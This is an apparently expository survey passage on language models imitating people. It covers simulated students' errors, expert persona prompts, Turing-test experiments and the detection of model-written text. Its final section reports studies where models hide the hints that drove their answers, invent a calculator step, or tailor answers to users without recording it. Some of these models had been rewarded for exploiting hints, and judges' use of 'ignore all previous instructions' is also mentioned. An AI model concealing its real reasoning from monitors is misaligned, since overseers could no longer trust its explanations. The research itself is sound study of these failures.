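HACHIMI-II uses the same profile without extra training. It describes the student in the third person and asks the model to predict what that student will do next. In one example, the problem asks for the average speed of a child who walks 300 metres to a town at 10 metres per minute and returns at 15. The whole trip is 600 metres and takes 50 minutes, so the answer is 12 metres per minute. The real student had answered 80 percent of earlier questions correctly but only 43 percent of word problems. From this record, the model predicted that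 the student would average the two speeds and get 12.5.

Fixed rules then turned the prediction into limits on the answer, such as one step of reasoning and no more than three sentences. The model wrote an answer within those limits, and had to try again if it broke them. The real pupil also got the problem wrong, but the data record only whether an answer was right, so we don't know if the pupil wrote 12.5.

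Predicting a student's mistakes uses the model's knowledge, while playing the student requires the model to suppress it. A model has to understand average speed, for example, to see where a pupil is likely to go wrong with it. Jiang and colleagues' simulated students averaged 38 percent on the Brazilian exam, close to the real students' 39 percent. When they removed the step that predicts how the student will handle each question, the simulated average rose to 80 percent. The student profile alone had little effect on the score.

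In a real tutoring conversation, one student expanded 3(n − 4) as 3n − 4. HACHIMI-II made the same mistake, while all four versions of role-play gave the correct 3n − 12. On one set of conversations, HACHIMI-II reproduced 57 percent of the real errors, compared with 11 percent for the best role-play method. An error counted as reproduced if a judge model gave the real and simulated errors the same labels for the kind of knowledge involved, the stage of the solution and the cause. But the paper's combined score implies that about three quarters of HACHIMI-II's errors didn't match any that the students made.

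### Following a stated misconception

A model that plays a particular student has to guess what the student believes. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, removed the need to guess by telling the model the student's misconception and asking which answer that misconception would produce. They used school mathematics questions for which experts had linked wrong answers to misconceptions. A student may think, for example, that the range of a list is its largest number. Given 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, this student would answer 17 instead of 27.

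GPT-4.1 solved 92.4 percent of the problems correctly, but chose the answer that matched the misconception only 66.3 percent of the time. It was worse at following a wrong rule stated in the prompt than at finding the right answer. Some of the failures may come from vague descriptions of the misconceptions. For example, "Doesn't subtract the smallest number from the largest" would fit several wrong answers, so even a highly capable model could not tell which one was intended.

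The models that were much better at mathematics were also better at this task. GPT-3.5 solved 74.1 percent of the problems and matched the misconception 40.6 percent of the time. The reading test, where the more capable model was less realistic, was a different kind of task. Ability helps a model work out the consequences of a stated mistake, but it doesn't help the model hold back when the prompt says only that the character is a child.

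Ross and Andreas also trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to simulate such mistakes. Their method, MISTAKE, starts with a plausible wrong answer, infers a misconception that could explain it, and simulates a student with that misconception. If the simulated student arrives at the original wrong answer, the example gets more weight in training. The method needs no examples of real students' errors, but it improved the model's match with stated misconceptions only modestly, from 40.8 to 44.4 percent.

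The check confirms that a misconception leads to a particular answer, but a simulated class also needs misconceptions that many children hold, which the check can't confirm. There is some indirect evidence that the method helps with this too. The share of generated wrong answers that matched ones written by experts rose from 23 to 37 percent, and experts usually choose wrong options they expect real students to pick.

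### Thinking aloud like a beginner

Reasoning too smoothly can also reveal that a beginner is simulated. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used recordings of 10 students thinking aloud while solving chemistry problems. They gave GPT-4.1 a student's last remark and asked it to produce the next one as a novice. When the remark was "Two atoms", it began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and wrote out a solution to the whole problem. When a student had asked for a second hint, it also explained the solution.

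The model's remarks were generally longer than the students' and followed more closely from what came before. Giving it the full problem and the tutor's feedback made both differences larger. The extra information let it write a better explanation, which a struggling student couldn't have done.

The researchers also asked GPT-4.1 for the probability that the student would get the next step right. Its average estimate was 69 percent, or 83 percent when it had the full problem and feedback, but the students succeeded only about 36 percent of the time. It was barely better than chance at predicting which steps they would get right. So asking a model to predict a student isn't enough by itself. Unlike HACHIMI-II, GPT-4.1 had no record of each student's earlier answers and no separate step for working out the likely error. The study was small, and its prompts were short and simple, so a more detailed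 prompt might have done better.

Borchers and colleagues suspect that the smoothness comes from training text, which contains many polished expert solutions and few records of people hesitating. Post-training probably contributes too. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) used real conversations to compare base models with assistants made from them. The base models predicted what people would write next more accurately, and their own messages were more varied. The best results came from having the base model write several possible messages and the assistant choose one. The study covered conversation rather than mistakes in schoolwork, so base models might still make poor simulated students.

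### Telling a model that it is an expert

Many people begin a prompt with a line such as "You are an expert physicist", hoping for a better answer. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports that expert roles usually improve performance or make no significant difference, but that irrelevant details about the character can lower it by almost 30 percentage points. The remedies the researchers tried worked only for the largest and most capable models.

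The effect on style is more consistent. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions about subjects such as medicine, law and science, with and without an expert role. Another model scored the answers out of 5. A simple expert role left accuracy at 4.05, raised depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. More detailed roles, chosen to suit each question, added more depth but reduced clarity further and slightly lowered accuracy. The simple role made little difference to the overall score on requests for advice, but lowered it from 4.44 to 4.33 on requests to explain a concept.

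These scores are weak evidence of expertise, because a judge may mistake technical vocabulary for depth. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, used detailed checklists for each task, which should reduce this problem, although a model still graded the answers. They compared real requests in which a user had assigned the chatbot a role with versions of the same requests without the role. With the role, scores for expert depth were between 8 and 20 percentage points higher in six of the eight models tested, and hardly changed in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B. Longer answers did not fully explain the gains. Scores for correctness also rose in seven models, by up to 9 points, but fell by about 5 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

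The same roles made all eight models worse at following simple instructions that a program could check, such as a word limit or a required ending. Accuracy on these fell by 17 to 30 points. In one example, the model has to write a hospital guideline without commas while playing a cardiologist. Real guidelines are full of commas, so the role and the instruction may conflict. With the role, the answer was more expert but included an invented reference. Across all the tasks, however, the roles had little effect on how often models made unsupported claims, with changes ranging from 2.5 points worse to 0.9 points better.

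The type of task may explain why some studies find better answers and others don't. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found both gains and losses. According to Ji and colleagues, the losses were on tasks that require a model to retrieve knowledge, and the gains were on tasks that depend on alignment, meaning how well a response fits what people want. An expert role can improve a model's many choices about what to include in a guideline, but a factual question with one short answer leaves very few choices to improve.

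### What an expert prompt can recover

If a role changes which speaker the model treats as likely, it can raise accuracy only to the level of the most accurate speaker the model can produce. In the earlier example of the careful expert and the careless poster, a prompt that removed all doubt about the speaker would raise the model's accuracy from 78.5 to 95 percent, the expert's level, and describing a more brilliant expert could not raise it further.

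Post-training already makes the Assistant a knowledgeable speaker. If the expert already has a weight of 99 percent, accuracy is about 94.5 percent, and even a perfect prompt adds only half a percentage point. This would explain why expert roles often fail to improve factual answers, though none of these studies tested the explanation directly.

A prompt can improve performance more when the model has an ability it doesn't use by default. Suppose a model can solve a physics problem if it writes out the steps, but normally gives a one-line answer. "You are a physicist" may lead it to list the known quantities, check the units and get the problem right. The prompt changes how the model works through the problem without supplying any physics. The forced "Alright" in the experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues may have helped a base model in the same way.

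Prompting a model to play a physicist can't supply a measurement that was never in the training text or the conversation. The model may still give a number with the right units and a confident explanation, because a physicist would be expected to know, and this makes the missing knowledge harder for a reader to notice.

To find out how a role improves a model's answers, a tester can give the model many attempts at the same problem without the role. If it sometimes succeeds, the role has probably made an existing ability more dependable. If it succeeds only with the role, the tester should check whether the role contains a hint. For example, "You are an expert in conservation of momentum" reveals which principle to use, which would also help a student.

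## What passing as human measures

A language model that plays a ten-year-old but gets nearly every reading question right is a poor imitation, because its answers are too good for a child that age. Alan Turing foresaw this problem when computers were still new, and suggested that a machine trying to pass as a person would have to hide some of its ability.

### Turing's imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the usual modern version, called the Turing test, a judge talks to one person and one machine, and both try to seem human.

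Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to deserve discussion, with the imitation game. He argued that if the meaning of "think" depends on how people commonly use the word, an opinion poll could answer the question, which would be absurd. An experimenter can run the game and count the interrogator's mistakes. Typed messages hide the machine's body and voice, which Turing thought irrelevant, but still allow questions on almost any subject.

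In Turing's sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet, finds a checkmate, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764. It answers 105,621, but the correct total is 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, but later in the paper he discusses the objection that perfect arithmetic would give a machine away. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose to confuse the interrogator. A machine that plays the game well could therefore do worse on an arithmetic test than a pocket calculator.

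Turing also considered the objection that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose the game for that reason. He called this objection very strong, but said it needn't trouble us if a machine can play the game well. So he could treat a win as meaningful without taking a loss to show that the machine couldn't think.

People sometimes give the test a pass mark of 30 percent, which comes from a forecast in the same paper. Turing guessed that in about 50 years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them after five minutes. He didn't say this would count as passing. A stricter standard, common in recent experiments, is that judges do no better than chance.

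### The game with modern language models

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provided the first good evidence that a machine could meet the stricter standard. The PNAS version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added an experiment with longer games.

The judge in each game used a split screen to chat with a human witness and a machine witness, then chose the one that seemed human. The participants were 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played up to eight rounds, usually half as a judge and half as a witness. Messages were limited to 300 characters and games to five minutes. The median length of the 1,023 games was 8 messages.

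In some earlier experiments, each judge saw a single witness and had to say whether it was human. A test with two witnesses is probably harder for a machine, because the judge can compare it directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

| Machine witness | All games | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
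| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona prompt | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with minimal prompt | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 with minimal prompt | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o with minimal prompt | 21% | 17% | 25% |

ELIZA is a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. Jones and Bergen included it to check that the judges could tell people from machines at all. If the judges had been guessing, ELIZA would have won about half its games too.

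In the minimal prompt, the researchers told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. They also gave it the rules, some recent news, and facts the human players would know, such as their pay or the psychology courses on offer. The persona prompt added instructions to play a young, fairly introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers had chosen this prompt after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models.

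The program also delayed the machine's messages to imitate the time a person would spend reading, thinking and typing. Jones and Bergen set the typing time at about 0.3 seconds per character, which added about 12 seconds to a 40-character reply. Turing's imaginary witness also paused before answering the sum.

### What the judges asked

Turing imagined questions about poetry, arithmetic and chess, but the judges mostly made small talk. They asked about daily life or personal details in 61 percent of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 percent. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Some judges could say only that their choice felt right. The most common reasons judges gave were the witness's writing style, such as a typo (27 percent), and the flow of the conversation (23 percent).

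Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that the training text contains a lot of writing about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, which a model can easily imitate. Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway.

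Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. One judge chose a witness because "They didn't know something that any AI should know." But some judges mistook ELIZA for a human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect an AI to be.

The students were better judges than the Prolific participants. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they were also more accurate with nearly every other kind of question. A shared background may have helped, since a student can ask another about places to have lunch on campus. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human over a fellow student in 69 percent of games.

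### Fifteen minutes instead of five

To give judges more than five minutes with each stranger, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games that judges couldn't end early. 205 Prolific participants played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the persona prompt. Judges picked it as the human in 59 percent of games, compared with 56 percent for LLaMa and 17 percent for ELIZA. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only just statistically significant, and LLaMa's could have been due to chance.

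GPT-5's 59 percent is well below the 76 percent that GPT-4.5 reached with Prolific participants, but this doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse at passing as human, because LLaMa's share also fell, from 65 to 56 percent, with the same model and character. Longer games may have helped the judges, or the new group may have been better at spotting machines. Both models still met the standard that judges do no better than chance.

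### Seeming more human than a person

A perfect imitation would win half its games, because the judge could only guess. GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of its games with the persona prompt, so the judges would have been right 73 percent of the time if they had reversed every verdict. They had evidently noticed a real difference between GPT-4.5 and people, and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Jones and Bergen explain this by saying that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how a person or an AI behaves. A machine can fit a judge's idea of a person better than a real person does, especially a dull or formal one. This also means the results could change quickly, since slang will no longer be a sign of a human once people expect chatbots to use it.

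One could object that a witness who wins too often is distinguishable from people. The researchers reply that some people would probably also beat others regularly at seeming human. They add that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had received the same instructions to act like an introverted 19-year-old. An experiment could test this by giving both witnesses the persona instructions.

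### Who deserves the credit for a pass

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's share of wins from 36 to 73 percent, so part of the credit seems to belong to the people who wrote it. In 2025 Jones and Bergen called this "a distinction without a difference". They argued that ELIZA's behaviour also came from its programmers, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. In the PNAS version they still say that the need for a prompt doesn't undermine the pass, but they find it significant that the models did so much worse without a persona.

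The result makes more sense if passing takes two abilities: playing a given character through an unpredictable conversation, and working out which character would convince a judge. The models showed the first, since the prompt couldn't contain replies to questions that nobody had asked yet. The researchers did most of the second themselves by comparing prompts and keeping the most successful one. Bergen draws a similar distinction in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that would take.

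The minimal prompt didn't ask the models to plan a character, so they may be better at it than these games suggest. A fairer test would let a model write several persona prompts, try them on judges, and keep the best, as the researchers did. The table also doesn't reliably show which model is best, because GPT-4o, which came last, played only with the minimal prompt. In an earlier experiment with a single witness, judges took GPT-4o for a person 77 percent of the time when it had a persona.

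### What the games leave untested

The judges were ordinary people with no training. They didn't learn after each game whether they had been right, so they had little chance to improve, and they weren't paid more for correct answers. Judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often did no better in either the short or the long games. This doesn't show how specialists would do, and Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, running games that last for hours, rewarding accuracy, and letting judges practice with feedback.

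An hour of questions would also demand more of a model. It would have to keep the details of its character's job and family consistent, since a judge could return to them later. The judge could also test its reasoning by setting a new problem and asking for an explanation. A model could answer "idk lol" once or twice without arousing suspicion, but probably not for an hour.

People usually read text without being able to question its author. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) studied this situation by showing 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions on the same topic, one real and one written by a model. The readers mistook the model's discussion for the real one 39 percent of the time. They identified the real discussion in 56 percent of pairs when Llama 3 70B had written the other, and in 66 percent when GPT-4o had.

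Bouleimen and colleagues treat Turing's 30 percent as a pass mark and conclude that the models exceeded it. But the readers did better than chance, so the models failed the stricter standard. The prompt only included an instruction for the models to behave like Reddit users, without describing any particular person, so a more detailed prompt might have produced more convincing discussions.

The most accurate readers said they had relied mainly on style, particularly a lack of sarcasm and humour and overly formal text. Several said the artificial comments were too long, although the models had instructions to roughly match the real users' word counts. The researchers suspect that the models said less in the same number of words.

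### Comparing the texts with software

Software can compare human and model text without relying on anyone's impression. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) asked models to write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They then trained a classifier on replies labelled as human or artificial and tested it on new ones. The classifier was right at least 85 percent of the time for every model on every site.

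The researchers tried to make the replies more realistic with examples of the user's writing, further training, and other methods. Even with the methods that worked best, the classifier was still right 70 to 80 percent of the time. Emotional tone remained a strong clue, as did toxicity, because real users were ruder. The base models Llama, Mistral and Apertus were harder to detect than models trained to follow instructions, which is consistent with preference training tending to favour politeness. A much larger version of Llama was no more human-like than the small ones.

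Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, used gzip, an ordinary program for compressing files. When a string of characters appears a second time, gzip can replace it with a short reference to the first, so repetitive text shrinks more. The measure is

compression ratio = compressed size / original size

A text of 3,000 bytes that compresses to 1,500 has a compression ratio of 0.5, and a lower ratio means a more regular text. In texts of just under 500 words, the models' writing had a lower ratio on average than people's. The two had a similar spread of common and rare words, so the extra regularity came mostly from how the words were arranged. The difference increased with length, and after about 20 sentences the ratio levelled off for human text but kept falling for the models' text.

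The same difference appeared between Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia in which a generative system rewrites the articles. It was weaker between Reddit and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where posts are much more fragmented.

Models also have difficulty imitating a particular writer. Alsadhan (2026), in *Decoding AI Authorship*, used short prompts to ask three models for poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth and tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. A program that used only eight measurements separated the imitations from the originals about as well as a large neural classifier did. The imitations came close to the originals in readability and sentence complexity, but not in perplexity, which was the most useful measurement. Perplexity is calculated from the average loss of a language model reading the text, in this case GPT-2:

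perplexity = e^(average loss in nats)

A loss of 3 nats per token gives a perplexity of about 20, equivalent to GPT-2 choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. A model writes by sampling from its predictions, so another model trained on similar text tends to assign the result fairly high probability. People more often write words to which both models would assign low probability.

Most people, unlike famous writers, have little text online. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested how well newer models could imitate 100 ordinary people who had written Amazon reviews. They measured style with a neural network that turns each review into a list of numbers. The more two reviews differ in style, the farther apart their lists are. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were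 0.37 apart. An imitation counted as successful if it was less than about 0.26 from the original.

Most of the models had trouble getting that close, even though the researchers had chosen reviewers with a consistent style, which should have made the task easier. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it had copied many sentences and phrases from the reviews it was supposed to imitate. Because a model can get close by copying, the distance is a misleading measure of skill at imitation.

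### Why readers miss what software finds

A difference that is too small to notice in one sentence can be obvious over many. Suppose a phrase appears in 30 percent of a model's sentences and 20 percent of a person's. Someone who sees one sentence and guesses "model" whenever the phrase appears will be right 55 percent of the time, if the writer is equally likely to be either. A program that counts the phrase in 100 sentences by the same writer, and guesses "model" if it appears at least 25 times, will be right about 88 percent of the time if the sentences are independent.

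Few readers would count anything across 100 sentences, and chats with a median length of 8 messages don't contain that many. Text length helps explain why compression separated long texts better than short posts, but it can't explain why the classifier that Pagan and colleagues used needed only one sentence. That program could combine many weak clues, and it had learned which ones to use from labelled examples, which the judges in the Turing test didn't have.

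People also tend to use prompts to correct the features they notice. Those who want a chatbot to seem human will think to ask for slang, typos and short replies, but hardly anyone would ask for a more natural distribution of commas. The text may then seem human to a reader while its less visible features stay the same.

Hadad and colleagues note that detection software often does much worse when someone paraphrases the text, when the subject changes, or when the text comes from a new model. A program that reliably identifies one model's tweets may be nearly useless on another model's emails. OpenAI withdrew its detector because it wasn't accurate enough.

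General descriptions of "AI style" go out of date for the same reason. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) surveyed 44 studies and found that model text was usually more formal, more repetitive and less varied in vocabulary than human text. But 25 of the studies used GPT-3.5, and only 9 tried more than one prompt. In the newer work by Hadad and colleagues, the GPT models had a fairly varied vocabulary, though their text was still easier to compress.

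The studies also cover different models, which limits how far their results can be compared.

| Study | Models tested | How likeness was judged |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, GPT-5, LLaMa-3.1-405B, GPT-4o | People asking questions |
| Bouleimen and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o | People reading discussions |
| Pagan and colleagues | Eight open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 70B | Trained classifier |
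| Hadad and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and the systems behind Grokipedia and Moltbook | Compression |
| Alsadhan | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Trained classifiers |
| Gupta and Ishihara | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus, GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast | Distance in style |

The models that passed with live judges were GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B. None of the software comparisons lists them, so a classifier trained on their conversations might do better or worse than these results suggest. The newest models in the table were available in January 2026, so later ones could be harder to detect.

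### Likeness is more than one quality

A text can resemble human writing by convincing someone who asks questions, convincing someone who only reads it, having the same statistics as human text, or matching one person's style. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another, and the measures can conflict. When Pagan and colleagues generated 20 replies and kept the one that was hardest to detect, that reply was less similar in meaning to what the user had actually written. Keeping the reply closest in meaning didn't reliably make it harder to detect. A claim that a model "writes like a human" should therefore specify the measure, just as a claim of human-level reasoning should specify which people the model was compared with.

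Greater knowledge can make a system less humanlike on some of these measures. GPT-4.5 has far more knowledge than ELIZA, which has almost none, yet with the minimal prompt it didn't do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. But knowledge reveals a machine only when the machine displays it. A model can feign ignorance of things most people don't know, and Bergen says the successful models won by making mistakes as a person would.

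Turing thought that the game could also reveal understanding. He compared it to an oral examination, where follow-up questions show whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a machine that has written a sonnet why it compared someone to a summer's day rather than a winter's day. But a judge who is looking for the human may count a quick, correct and detailed answer against the witness, even though an examiner would give credit for it.

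## Whether the written steps are the reasoning behind the answer

An examiner who asks a student to explain an answer expects to hear how the student reached it. But a language model can give a correct answer and then a correct explanation that has little to do with how it reached the answer.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from 2024, to give the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), traced the calculation inside the network and found that the model had used a different method.

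The model had worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. The other path found only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, because the estimate also fits 94 and the last digit also fits 85. But any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, the answer has to be 95.

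Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one usually takes part in several unrelated calculations. The researchers therefore trained a second network, with 30 million features, to imitate the model's neuron layers. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls the result a "replacement model". For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features affected one another and the answer, removed those with little effect, and grouped similar ones by hand. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, is a hypothesis about the original model. They tested it by suppressing or swapping features in that model.

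In one such test, the model predicted the year 1995 for a citation to volume 36 of the journal Polymer. The text has no plus sign, but 1995 is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model evidently used the same arithmetic feature in very different kinds of text.

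Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. The graphs also don't show how the model selects which earlier tokens to use. So there is good evidence that both paths exist, but weaker evidence that nothing else contributed to the answer.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain sums from human explanations, which commonly describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its parameters until its answers were correct, and nothing made its explanations match the method it used. The model also gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation wasn't a misleading chain of thought. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, those words would have been in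 its input when it produced 95, and might well have helped it reach that answer.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found both faithful and unfaithful chains in the same model. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model did work out that the square root of 64 is 8. Suggesting a different final answer didn't change that step.

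Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. In one version, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In another, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Because the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, the model divided 4 by 5 and reported 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought changed to arrive at the new one.

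The final answer of 4 did follow from the written 0.8, but the chain did not show where the 0.8 came from. Whether an answer depends on the written steps is therefore a separate question from whether those steps show what influenced them, and experimenters test the two in different ways.

### Whether models mention the hints they use

Experimenters plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions using it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this design to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Turpin and colleagues biased prompts in several ways, such as by arranging the worked examples so that the correct option's position followed a pattern, or by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested option, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and never mentioned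 the bias.

Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the idea to models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. Reinforcement learning on outcomes improved these rates only modestly before they levelled off. Models rewarded for exploiting hints learned to use them but mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time, as one would expect when the reward depends only on the final answer.

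Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model changed its answer to that option, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

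| What the hint told the model | Share of chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag beside the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 percent, nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's suggested explanations for the difference are that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the judges used different criteria.

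Measured faithfulness depends heavily on how the chains are judged. A second method searched them for phrases that signal acknowledgement of the hint and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. For the professor hint, it found acknowledgement in 97.3 percent of cases, compared with 53.9 percent under the first method. The two methods may differ on a chain in which the model mentions the professor, says it will check, and then argues for the professor's option. The second method also moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh to first among the models. A faithfulness rate therefore means little without the wording of the hint and the standard for acknowledging it.

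Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned a hint that had influenced the answer, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. Young calls this suppression, but the gap may be partly due to brevity, since a final answer is usually a summary.

The newest experiment asks for more than a mention of the hint. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt contained evidence of the user's own views. The researchers counted how often the model's answer took the user's side, and how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer. They combined the two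 into a measure of silent tailoring:

silent tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and 80 percent of those record the decision, the rate is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence was a raw document, such as a browsing history, than when it was a plain summary. They also recorded it less often when the same text came from a tool the model had supposedly called than when it was in the user's message. This second difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably eliminate it.

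An answer can also match the user's preference by coincidence, in which case the model made no decision to record. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the same model had taken no firm position without the evidence. The comparison between the two locations is still more convincing than any single rate. It also suggests that the earlier experiments, which put the hint in the prompt, may have been easier than what models face when they search files and read email for their users.

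### Leaving something out and making something up

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint experiments don't distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A network performs a huge number of operations in parallel, so any account a few paragraphs long has to omit most of them. A chain of thought could describe real steps and still leave out the hint.

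They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. By the usual standard, at least 80 percent of the chains were unfaithful because they didn't mention the hint. They then replaced each of those chains with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many tests, more than 20 percent of the answers changed, and in one test about 60 percent did. In those cases the answer had depended on the chain, even though the chain didn't mention the hint. They also found that part of a hint's influence could pass through the chain without appearing in it, much as the suggested 4 influenced the cosine.

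Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question, reasoning that a model that merely leaves things out should eventually mention the hint. With 16 attempts, one model mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90 percent of cases. The other two stayed below 50 percent, and extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in tags or formatting. Even with the first model, someone who reads only one chain may not learn about the hint. Their objection is a good argument against the claim that chains of thought are empty decoration, but it doesn't help a reader who needs to know what influenced a particular answer.

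Other evidence suggests that models' explanations contain real information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that when a second model tried to predict a model's behaviour, reading that model's explanations corrected up to about a third of the wrong predictions. The paper reached the same conclusion with chains of thought. But unfaithful chains also appear without planted hints. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments can't be the real reason for the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used contradictions of this kind on standard test questions, and found that models trained to reason were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

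How much it matters whether the written steps are the model's actual reasoning depends on what the reader wants from them. A mathematician can check a written proof line by line, and a valid proof is valid however the model found the result. A patient who asks a chatbot to recommend a treatment can't check the reasoning as easily, and would want to know if the recommendation was actually influenced by a brand name in an email. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests for its models.

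### Training on steps that make no sense

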